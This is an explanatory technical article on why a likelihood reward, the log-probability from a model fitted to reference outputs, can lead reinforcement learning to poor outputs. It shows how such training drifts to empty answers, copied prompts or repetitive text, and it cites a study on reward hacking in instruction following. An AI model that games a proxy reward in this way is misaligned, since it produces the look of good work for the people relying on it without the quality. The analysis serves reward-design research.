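# Using a maximum-likelihood model of reference outputs as a reward, and why optimisation can drive it to poor outputs

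## What a likelihood reward is and what it is meant to measure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers can train one on examples of good text, adjusting it to make those examples more probable. They can also use reinforcement learning, where they have the model generate text, score each attempt with a number (the reward), and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more common. To use a likelihood reward, they combine these methods. They train one model on the examples, then use the probability it assigns to a text as the reward for training another model.

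A likelihood reward is attractive because example outputs are easier to find than scores. Reinforcement learning works well on mathematics problems with known answers and on programs with tests to pass, because a computer can check the result. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out that this approach does not extend naturally to long proofs or open-ended answers, even though reference answers often exist for them. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) similarly notes that checkable tasks are relatively scarce while expert demonstrations are plentiful, for instance in the highly upvoted answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A likelihood reward uses such examples to score text that nobody has rated.

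Rewarding likelihood can also make responses worse. In an experiment from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a direct likelihood bonus raised the average log-likelihood of a model's responses from -1.50 to -0.68 per token, while their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes the input and the prefix (the tokens so far) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A random draw picks one, the prefix grows by that token, and the process repeats until the draw lands on a special end token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the consequence. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is the product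 of the step-by-step probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before step $t$ and the last token $y_T$ is the end token. Products of this kind shrink fast. Twenty tokens at a probability of 0.7 apiece multiply to about 0.0008, although every single choice was a comfortable favourite. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms (natural ones throughout), which turn the product into a sum:

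$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A log-probability is never above zero, and a value nearer zero means a more probable text. The formula allows the end token to come first, in which case the output is empty and its probability is a single factor instead of a product of many.

### Fitting a model and training on its scores

Reference outputs are outputs that people have written to show what is wanted for a range of inputs. Maximum likelihood means choosing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers $\theta$ inside it, so that the reference outputs get the highest possible probability. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, in which case they call the procedure supervised fine-tuning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as directly maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrated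 responses. The fitted model is $p_{\text{MLE}}$.

There is another way to describe the same procedure, and it matters later. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how badly one distribution matches another. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and swapping the two distributions changes its value. Write $p_{\text{human}}$ for the distribution of outputs that people actually produce. Then

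$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{human}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{human}}}[\log p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{human}}}[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}$ means the average over outputs drawn from $p$. The parameters appear only in the right-hand term. Making the divergence small is therefore the same thing as making the average log-probability of human outputs large. Nobody has $p_{\text{human}}$ itself, only a finite sample from it, but Aboulalaâ shows that the identity holds exactly when the collected data take its place. This direction, with the average over reference outputs, is the forward KL. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{human}})$, averages over the model's own outputs.

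A developer can freeze the fitted model and use $\log p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x)$ as a reward. The model trained on this reward is called the policy, $\pi$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here each action is a token, which the policy chooses based on the input and the preceding tokens. The policy is trained to maximise the average reward of its outputs.

The choice of texts that the frozen model scores makes a large difference. In on-policy training, the model scores whatever outputs the policy generates, and an update shifts the policy towards those with high scores. Offline training uses a fixed set of outputs, and if those are the reference outputs, the model scores nothing else. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, chose the offline setting for their algorithm, GOLD. They consider $p_{\text{MLE}}$ a reasonable approximation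 to $p_{\text{human}}$ on the demonstrations but a poor reward in general, because it can assign high probability to low-quality outputs.

Developers can also use the fitted model to score individual tokens, instead of giving each text a single score. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning already learns an implicit reward for every token, which they recover by comparison with a baseline.

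### Quality as human likelihood

*How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) gives a reason to use the probability of a text or image as a measure of its quality. Huszár assumed that whether a sample seems natural to a person depends on its surprisal, the negative log-probability of the sample under that person's expectations. He also assumed that these expectations match the distribution of things that naturally occur. If both assumptions hold, the best generator is the one whose samples have the lowest average surprisal under the natural distribution.

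Pang and He brought the idea to text generation. Because the importance of fluency, correctness and interestingness varies by task, they defined quality more generally, as the probability that a human would have written the output in that context, $p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)$. This probability can't be computed, so they approximate it with the fitted model.

A likelihood reward therefore works only if quality tracks $p_{\text{human}}$ and $p_{\text{MLE}}$ tracks $p_{\text{human}}$ on the texts being scored. These conditions fail for different reasons, though people often conflate them, and a better model can fix only the second.

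There is some evidence that probability tracks human judgement. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They modelled helpfulness as true usefulness plus a weight times the log-likelihood under a base model, meaning one trained only on general text. The weight was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero, so raters preferred likelier text. But differences in correctness ratings can't explain this preference, since the ratings were equal within each pair. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a bias towards the familiar, which would mean that likelihood measures how typical a text is.

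### Coverage and precision

Even if quality and human likelihood were the same thing, the fitted model has been through training for a different job. Pang and He put the two objectives next to each other. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{human}}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

whereas evaluation, on their definition of quality, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

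The same two distributions appear in both, with their roles exchanged.

The training objective requires the model to give some probability to everything people write. If the model gives probability zero to an output that people sometimes write, the logarithm is minus infinity, and so is the whole average. How much probability it gives to outputs people never write barely matters. Aboulalaâ writes that forward KL puts no penalty on that probability. This is right about the direct penalty, but there is a small indirect one, because probabilities sum to one and any probability given to bad outputs is missing from good ones. A model that takes 5% of its probability evenly from the good outputs and spreads it over bad ones loses only about 0.05 in average log-probability.

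The evaluation objective measures precision. It averages over what the model writes, so a single output that no person would ever produce makes the average minus infinity, but good human outputs that the model never writes don't lower it. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, argue that people who use a model to generate text usually want precision, because one bad output can leave a lasting poor impression, while they probably won't notice if the model never writes a particular sentence, especially if it can write another that differs by one interchangeable word.

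If precision is the only objective, a model can get the best possible score by always writing the single most likely output, the mode of $p_{\text{human}}$. Huszár noticed this problem and proposed rewarding variety as well by adding the model's entropy, the average surprisal of its own samples. Maximising this sum is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, whose optimum is again an exact match with $p_{\text{human}}$.

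On-policy training with a plain likelihood reward maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x)]$, which is the evaluation objective with the fitted model substituted for people. The reward has no entropy term, so the optimal policy always outputs the mode of $p_{\text{MLE}}$. Maximum likelihood trains the model to cover the reference outputs and only weakly penalises stray probability on bad outputs. Reinforcement learning then searches for the output to which that model assigns the highest probability.

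### The commonest human answer

Even if $p_{\text{MLE}}$ equalled $p_{\text{human}}$ exactly, its mode would be the output people write most often, which can still be a bad answer. High probability "means typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it, and the training objective has no term for whether a statement is true.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this problem with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the text a model learned from makes that answer likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful description of mirrors, while the largest said you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Those models are long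 out of date, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions may have exploited other weaknesses, but the argument doesn't depend on the scores. Where people commonly repeat a falsehood, a model that fits their writing more closely will assign that falsehood a higher probability.

Code repair also shows a gap between resembling human output and being correct. According to *Right in the Right Way*, supervised fine-tuning on human bug fixes produces small, human-looking patches that do not reliably fix the bug. In open-ended dialogue, the risk is bland replies. Pang and He warn that if people are very likely to give one common reply, their method may concentrate on it, and they suggest an extra reward for specificity.

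Direct comparisons of probability with quality ratings support the same conclusion. For *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) generated stories and news summaries by several methods, some searching for probable text and others sampling at random, and collected over 3,000 annotated examples. Quality rose with probability only up to a point. Highly rated texts tended to have a surprisal close to the model's entropy, roughly as expected of a random sample from the model, while poorly rated stories were skewed towards much lower surprisal, that is, towards being too probable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also summarises the literature as showing that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. The 2022 experiment took its probabilities from fitted models (GPT-2 and BART, both small by current standards), so it cannot distinguish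 a failure of the assumption about quality from errors in the fit.

### A worked example

A toy case makes the separation clean. For some input, people give 1,000 different answers, all equally good, each 20 tokens long and each with probability 0.001. They never write anything else. Human likelihood and quality agree perfectly here, by construction, so anything that goes wrong comes from the fitted model. Suppose that model has the following probabilities:

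| Output | How many | Human probability of each | Fitted probability of each | Fitted share in total | Log-probability of each under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 95% | -6.96 |
| Empty output | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% | -4.61 |
| Other bad output | 40,000 | 0 | 0.000001 | 4% | -13.8 |

By the standard of its own training this is an excellent model. The average log-probability of a human answer is -6.96, and a perfect model would reach -6.91. Someone who samples from it gets a good answer 95% of the time. (How the other 5% ends up on bad outputs is a question about fitting.)

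Used as a reward, the fitted model correctly ranks every good answer far above each of the 40,000 miscellaneous bad outputs. But it ranks the one remaining bad output, the empty output, highest of all. The empty output scores -4.61, which makes it about ten times as probable as any good answer.

The good answers are collectively 95 times as probable as the empty output, but each one scores lower because a reward scores one text at a time and the thousand good answers split their probability. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, do the same calculation for a model with no fitting error, trained on data in which a bad output, drawn from a set of ten, occasionally replaces a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one remains the most probable output until a third of the data is bad. If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, a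 bad output becomes the most probable once the bad share passes about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$, which is far too rare for anyone to encounter by sampling. In the example above, a single bad output becomes the most probable once its probability exceeds 0.00095.

A policy that wrote only the good answers would earn an average reward of -6.96. One that returned nothing, every time, would earn -4.61.

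## Fitting the model and why poor outputs keep probability

The fitted model in the worked example puts 5% of its probability on answers nobody would write, including 1% on the empty output, and its training loss barely shows it. Only the 1,000 good answers enter the forward KL, each with a human probability of 0.001 and a fitted probability of 0.00095:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{human}} \,\|\, p_{\text{MLE}}) = 1000 \times 0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{0.00095} \approx 0.051 \text{ nats}$$

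(A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithms are natural.) The reverse KL also includes the term $0.01 \log(0.01/0)$ for the empty output, so it is infinite.

### How little misplaced probability costs

Misplaced probability is cheap well beyond the example. Take a perfect model $p$ and replace a fraction $e$ of it with any noise distribution $n$, so that the new model is $q = (1-e)\,p + e\,n$. The noise term can't be negative, so for every output $q(y) \ge (1-e)\,p(y)$, and therefore

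$$-\log q(y) \le -\log p(y) - \log(1-e)$$

This is true of every output, so it is also true of the average over reference outputs. The loss therefore rises by at most $-\log(1-e)$ per sequence, whatever the noise is and however long the sequences are. It rises by exactly that much if the noise never produces a reference output, as in the worked example.

| Share of noise | Largest rise in loss per sequence (nats) | Per token, 20 tokens | Per token, 500 tokens |
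|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.0014 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.0092 |

Developers usually track loss per token. On 500-token texts, a model that writes noise 99 times out of 100 and otherwise matches a perfect model has a loss less than 0.01 nats per token higher than the perfect model's.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) made this argument about images in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, crediting it to van den Oord and Dambre. They point out that the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands of nats even for 32-by-32-pixel images, so a penalty of 4.6 nats would go unnoticed. The argument also works in reverse. If a model produces near-copies of training images 99% of the time and samples from another model 1% of the time, nearly all its samples look real, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.6 nats below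 the other model's. They conclude that likelihood and the look of samples are "largely independent".

These models were built to illustrate a point, though. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier study in which likelihood did correlate with how well samples fooled human observers, although it used small image patches and only models fitted by minimising the same KL. The bound shows how bad a model with a good loss could be, but how bad real models are depends on why they give probability to poor outputs.

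### Where the misplaced probability comes from

One reason poor outputs can keep probability is that the model family can't match the data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to points from several clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit spread probability over all the clusters and the empty space between them, while the fits from two other objectives concentrated on one cluster.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example with sequences, presented here with 100 tokens, each 0 or 1. In 99% of contexts the tokens are fair coin flips, and in the other 1% they are all 1s. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, shared by both kinds of context. At $\theta = 0$ it predicts fair coin flips everywhere, which is exactly right in the common contexts. At $\theta = 1$ it predicts a 1 with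 probability 0.73 in the rare contexts, but also with probability 0.525 in the common ones.

Maximum likelihood chooses $\theta = 1$. This lowers the loss in the rare context by 0.38 nats per token, or 38 nats over the sequence, which becomes 0.38 after weighting by 1%. It raises the loss in the common context by only about 0.12. Common sequences then average 52.5 ones instead of 50, an error of half a standard deviation. This happens even with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and the gap between the maximum-likelihood fit and the best available one grows in proportion to sequence length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap does not grow with length when the family contains the true distribution. When the family doesn't contain it, no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this growth.

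Real language models have at least one such limit, the softmax bottleneck. They compute scores for a large vocabulary from a much shorter internal vector, which restricts the combinations of next-token distributions they can express. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) singles this out as a well-defined source of overestimated probabilities. It is probably not the main one. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took the true next-token counts for about 84,000 contexts and fitted them with a table limited only by the bottleneck. The table matched the counts much better than even the largest trained models did. (84,000 contexts is a small set beside the roughly 300 billion predictions in training, so the limit may tighten at full size.)

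Finite data is another reason poor outputs keep probability. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 reference answers for the worked example. Each good answer has a $0.999^{2000}$ chance of not appearing, or about 13.5%, so about 135 of the 1,000 will be missing. A model that gave them zero probability would have infinite loss on fresh human answers. To avoid this, the model has to give some probability to text outside the references, without examples to show which of that text is good. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls this problem missing mass, and notes that a few uncovered responses can make the loss infinite even when the model covers the rest well. Arbitrary facts can't be inferred from other examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower bound on a base model's errors for such facts, using birthdays as an example. If someone's birthday is absent from the training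 data, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

The architecture adds some stray probability of its own. Models turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so, as *MixCE* (2023) points out, the model has support everywhere: every token keeps some probability after every prefix. Training reduces it slowly. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyse a simplified case, one context with $k$ equally good next tokens in a vocabulary of $d$. Late in training, the remaining KL is about

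$$\frac{k(d-k)}{t\,d}$$

where $t$ is training time. When it is small, this KL is also roughly the total probability of the wrong tokens, so halving that probability takes twice the training. It also grows with the number of good continuations.

That last result conflicts with *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), which treats a fitted model as the true distribution plus some smoothing and assumes less smoothing where many next tokens are plausible. Zucchet and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained on synthetic text with known next-word probabilities. Among equally frequent contexts, the model gave more probability to invalid continuations when there were more valid ones.

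With noisy references, by contrast, the model may be fitting its data correctly. If a collection fault had left 1% of the references in the worked example blank, a perfect fit would give the empty output a probability of 0.01, as in the table, and more data from the same source would not correct this. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this noise from the uncertainty that comes from a sentence having several valid translations. The paper reports that models spread too much probability over the possible outputs.

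The last source is prefixes that never occur in training. By the chain rule, forward KL splits into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{human}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p_{\text{human}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

A prefix that people never write has weight zero in this sum, so no training example corrects the model's predictions after it. The model extrapolates those predictions from other prefixes. When a policy produces a strange text, the text's likelihood reward is largely a sum of such extrapolations.

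### Huszár's argument against likelihood

Huszár's 2015 paper started from the problem of unseen prefixes. Once models of the time had generated an unlikely prefix, they often continued with what looked like random symbols. Bengio and colleagues had proposed to fix this with scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true tokens in the training prefixes with tokens the model has generated, and replaces more of them as training goes on.

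Huszár worked through the case of two-token sequences. When a generated token replaces the first one, the second still comes from the original sentence, so it has no connection to the model's new input. The best prediction is then the overall frequency of each second token. If every prefix token is replaced, the optimal model learns how common each token is at each position and ignores the context. Even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would fail to recover the human distribution.

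He concluded that the prefixes were a symptom of a problem with the objective. When a model can't match human output, forward KL tends to make it over-generalise, while reverse KL, the objective he preferred, tends to make it leave things out. If the only purpose is to generate natural-looking samples, omissions are less harmful, so likelihood is the wrong objective.

Huszár acknowledged a practical obstacle to this argument. A finite set of references gives probability zero to everything outside it, so the reverse KL from a smooth model to the data is infinite and cannot be minimised directly. He proposed using a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL, approximated by adversarial training. The argument also depends on the model being unable to match the data, since both forward and reverse KL reach zero only at an exact match. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls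 entropy in distillation*, add that close to a match even the gradients of the two divergences agree to first order, so the choice between them matters only while a substantial gap remains between the model and the data.

They also show what the gap looks like in current models. Suppose training has converged, and consider multiplying all of a model's output scores by a constant slightly above or below one. At an optimum this can't improve the loss, so the slope with respect to the constant is zero. Working out that slope shows that the average log-probability of the tokens in the data equals the average log-probability of tokens drawn from the model after the same prefixes. In other words, the model's entropy equals its loss. Since the loss is the entropy of the data plus the forward KL,

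$$H(\text{model}) = H(\text{data}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

The model's remaining error appears as extra spread in its distribution. Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy tracked loss closely in two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, even though training had stopped before full convergence. On average, these models therefore err as Huszár predicted, by assigning too much probability to text outside the data. But because this is an average over tokens, a model can still greatly overestimate the probability of particular outputs, and a single such overestimate can make the reward fail.

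### Too much in total, or one output too high

A fitted model can have two problems that people often confuse. If poor outputs have a high total probability, many samples will be bad. A single poor output can also have a higher probability than any good one, in which case a search for the highest score will find it. Either problem can occur without the other, as three alternative fits to the worked example show.

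| Fit | Forward KL (nats) | Bad samples | Each good answer | Most probable bad output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% spread evenly over 50,000 bad outputs | 0.051 | 5% | 0.00095 | 0.000001 |
| 99% spread evenly over a billion bad outputs | 4.6 | 99% | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.1% on the empty output alone | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.001 |

The model with 99% noise is useless for generating text, but when used as a reward it gives every good answer about 10,000 times the probability of any bad one. The model with 0.1% noise has by far the best loss and samples of the three, but a policy that maximised its score would return an empty answer.

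Theis and colleagues describe the first of these situations for images. A mixture that generates noise 99% of the time can still classify real images or fill in their missing pixels almost as well as its good component alone. The good component assigns a real image so much more probability than the noise component does that the noise component barely affects the result.

Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A model that fits these stories perfectly will make about ten errors per story, and only one sample in 38,000 will have none. (The paper gives this chance as $10^{-100}$, but $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003.) Yet the most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than any particular misspelling.

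Softmax leakage and gaps in the data mostly spread probability thinly over many poor outputs, which hurts sampling. Maximisation suffers when the references repeat the same fault, such as a blank or a copied input, because the model then concentrates probability on a single poor output.

The usual guarantees apply to a model's samples. Rohatgi and colleagues note that, for any quality score between 0 and 1, the average score of these samples is lower than that of human outputs by at most the Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of how much two distributions differ. For the fitted model that gives the empty output 0.1% probability, this distance is about 0.03, so its samples are almost as good as human outputs on any such score. There is no equivalent guarantee for the model's single most probable output.

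### Whether scale removes the problem

Larger models have lower loss, so by the entropy identity they also leak less, at least after prefixes taken from the data. The improvement is much smaller after prefixes the models generated themselves. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own generations with their loss on human text. The two start close, but the entropy rises as the generation gets longer.

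To predict how scale affects derailing, Cao and colleagues analysed a simple model that derails when it generates a token it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, the chance of derailing at each step falls with the amount of training data $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely falls, because more data keeps adding new rare tokens. For code, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about -0.33.

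Measurements on four model families, from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, roughly agreed. The gap between entropy and loss shrank as models grew, with an exponent of about -0.3 for code. For encyclopedia articles and stories, the exponent was near zero in older families and about -0.13 in newer ones. At an exponent of -0.10, reducing the error tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times as much data. Lower sampling temperatures and instruction tuning reduced the entropy much faster but raised the loss on human text.

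Izzo's comparison with training counts shows where some of the remaining error lies. Across Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the fit generally improved with size, and about a fifth of the sampled contexts matched the counts almost perfectly. Most of the worst mismatches were in contexts that occur only once or twice, where the counts are unreliable. But some contexts with over 10,000 occurrences also fitted badly, mainly those with many real continuations. One was a line of code that ends just before the name of a new variable. It occurs 14,151 times, yet the 12-billion-parameter model would still have to move 79% of its probability to match the counts. The two largest Pythia models had a flaw in their initial settings, which may have made them worse than their size suggests. Zucchet and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that scale mitigates the difficulty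 "but only asymptotically".

None of these studies includes a frontier model, and all of them measure how much probability is misplaced. Ranking is harder to fix with scale because, as with the scientific abstracts, the probability a bad output needs to outrank a good one depends on how many good answers there are. Suppose people's answers to an open-ended question are 500 tokens long and average half a nat of surprisal per token. A typical good answer then has a probability of about $10^{-109}$, even under a perfect model. A bad output with probability $10^{-50}$ would add only about $10^{-50}$ nats to the loss and would never turn up in a sample, but it would outscore a typical good answer by a factor of $10^{59}$.

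## Checking which outputs the fitted model scores highest

A fitted model's highest-scoring outputs may never appear in a sample, so a developer who wants to check a likelihood reward before training on it has to search for those outputs and read them. Machine translation researchers did this early because they treated the highest-scoring translation as the system's answer.

### Searching for the true maximum

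Translation systems usually look for the highest-scoring translation with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations (the beam size), extends each by every possible token, selects the best-scoring results and repeats. Greedy decoding keeps only one. Either method can discard the beginning of the highest-scoring translation (the mode) if it scores badly early on, so neither is guaranteed to find it.

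*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds the translation the model scores highest, if it runs to completion. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding a token to a partial translation can never raise its score. Once the search has a complete translation with score $\gamma$, it can therefore drop any partial translation scoring below $\gamma$, and all its continuations. It takes its first $\gamma$ from beam search, explores the remaining possibilities depth-first, and raises $\gamma$ whenever it finds a better complete translation. At each step it tries the end token first, because finishing a translation early may raise $\gamma$ and let it drop more partial translations.

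In the worked example, the empty output sets $\gamma$ to -4.61 at the first step. If the 20 tokens of a good answer are equally probable, each has a probability of about 0.706 and lowers the running score by 0.348 nats. After 14 tokens the running score is -4.87, which is below $\gamma$, so the program abandons the answer with six tokens left.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran their exact search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test set, WMT15. For 51.8% of them, including nearly all those longer than 40 tokens, the model scored the empty string highest. With a larger and better model, this still happened for 25.8% of sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts overlap with a human translation. Exact search had a BLEU of 2.1. Beam search with a beam size of 10 had a BLEU of 30.3, even though it missed the model's highest-scoring translation for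 57.7% of the sentences.

Beam search worked because it often missed the model's highest-scoring translation. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 reduced these misses only slightly, to 53.6%, but the translations became shorter and BLEU fell. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, collect other problems with wide beams. Ott and colleagues had found that wider beams produce more copies of the source sentence. Another group found translations with an unlikely opening followed by an almost certain continuation. A reward's top outputs may show the same pattern, because a strange opening lowers the total log-probability only once and the predictable tokens after it lower it very little. A loop can score well in the same way, since each repetition makes the next one more predictable.

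### Why short outputs win

If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.01 at the start, a 20-token answer scores higher than the empty output only if its tokens have a geometric mean probability above 0.794. The threshold rises to 0.955 for a 100-token answer and 0.991 for a 500-token answer. Good writing seldom has averages that high, because a writer nearly always has several acceptable ways to continue.

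Longer answers score lower mainly because they involve more of these choices. In the worked example, a good answer scores low almost entirely because it shares its probability with 999 others. If people always gave the same 20-token answer, the model could give it a probability near 0.95, and the empty output would score much lower. Yoshida and colleagues found the expected pattern in a Chinese–English translation model. The probability of an empty translation declined only moderately as the source sentence got longer, while the number of possible translations grows much faster. The empty translation was therefore more often the mode for longer sentences, even though it was sampled less often.

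Forbidding empty outputs can leave truncated ones scoring highest. Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. On the 73% of sentences where they ran this test, many of the highest-scoring translations were only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length.

Fixing the length exactly worked much better. On a smaller subset containing 48% of the sentences, exact search limited to the length of the human translation scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search. Dividing each translation's score by its number of tokens also stopped the outputs from being too short, but the result was 36.4 BLEU, slightly worse than beam search. Yoshida and colleagues printed many of the highest-scoring translations of each length up to 12 tokens, and nearly all were fluent and relevant once the length allowed a complete sentence. They also point out that length correction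 doesn't help when the model gives a high score to a copy of the source sentence, because the copy is about as long as a translation.

### Top-scoring outputs of language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot.

| Model | Training | Instructions with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
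| LLaMA-7B | General text | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | LLaMA-7B, then instructions with responses | 16% |
| Guanaco | LLaMA-7B, then instructions with responses | 7.7% |

Alpaca and Guanaco most resemble the fitted model in a likelihood reward, because their developers fine-tuned them on reference responses. Those responses were always complete, which probably explains the lower rates. But fine-tuning did not ensure that the remaining modes were good responses. For 46 of the instructions, Alpaca's highest-scoring response was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and the base model's often repeated the prompt.

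The result of this check also depends on which inputs are tested. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly answered requests for a single fact, while the instructions for which Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes were generally much more open-ended. A developer who inspected only factual questions could wrongly conclude that the reward was sound.

Training choices can greatly change how often a model's highest-scoring output is empty. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) extended exact search to find a model's ten highest-scoring translations. Their standard English–German model, trained with label smoothing, scored the empty translation highest for 64.7% of sentences. Label smoothing is a common technique that trains a model to leave a little probability on every token. Without it, the rate was 34.9%. For a model with extra training on machine-made translations, it was 0.9%.

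A model that rarely scores an empty output highest may still rank other outputs badly. Yan and colleagues compared the models' rankings with an automatic measure of translation quality. The rankings matched that measure clearly better than chance among random samples, but only about as well as a random shuffle among the highest-scoring translations. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since translations picked for their high scores differ less in score. But training a policy on a likelihood reward moves it from outputs like the random samples towards the highest-scoring ones, where the ranking gives almost no information about quality.

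Exact search is slow and usually impractical for long outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that finding a language model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. The developer can therefore run a partial check that takes little compute, by writing down suspicious outputs, such as an empty response, a copy of the prompt, a stock refusal or one phrase repeated up to the length limit, and comparing their scores with those of the reference outputs. In the worked example, two evaluations would expose the problem, but the check only covers failures that somebody has thought of.

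### The likelihood trap

High-scoring text can be bad even when its length is fixed. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 continue short passages for exactly 30 tokens. They selected 100 outputs covering a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

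Average ratings rose with log-probability until about -58, or -1.9 per token, and then fell. The paper calls this the likelihood trap. In one example, the prompt is a passage about an American football team's start to the season. A reasonable continuation about the team's players had a log-probability of -74. Another continuation, with a log-probability of -14, finished the sentence and then began repeating the prompt word for word.

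Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so random samples would rarely include outputs from that region. The curve is good evidence that ratings turn downwards, but it comes from one model and averages only five sentences per point, and -58 has no significance for other models or lengths. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports a result that fits the general pattern. It looked for stretches of generated text with low perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and found that incoherent and looping text had surprisingly low perplexity. It warns against relying on perplexity alone to detect such text.

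### Typical text and probable text

Meister and colleagues proposed an explanation in their 2022 paper on probability and quality. People use language to convey information, and surprisal measures how much information a text carries. Text with very little information may be dull, and text with too much may be hard to follow. They therefore expected text to seem human when its surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language.

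A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how the most probable output can be atypical. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a log-probability of -51.1. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of -67.3, which makes it about 11 million times less probable. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and together they account for 8% of all outcomes, whereas all heads comes up about once in $10^{22}$ attempts. Typical sequences have a surprisal (negative log-probability) near the entropy of the 100 flips, which is 67.3 nats, while the surprisal of all heads is well below it.

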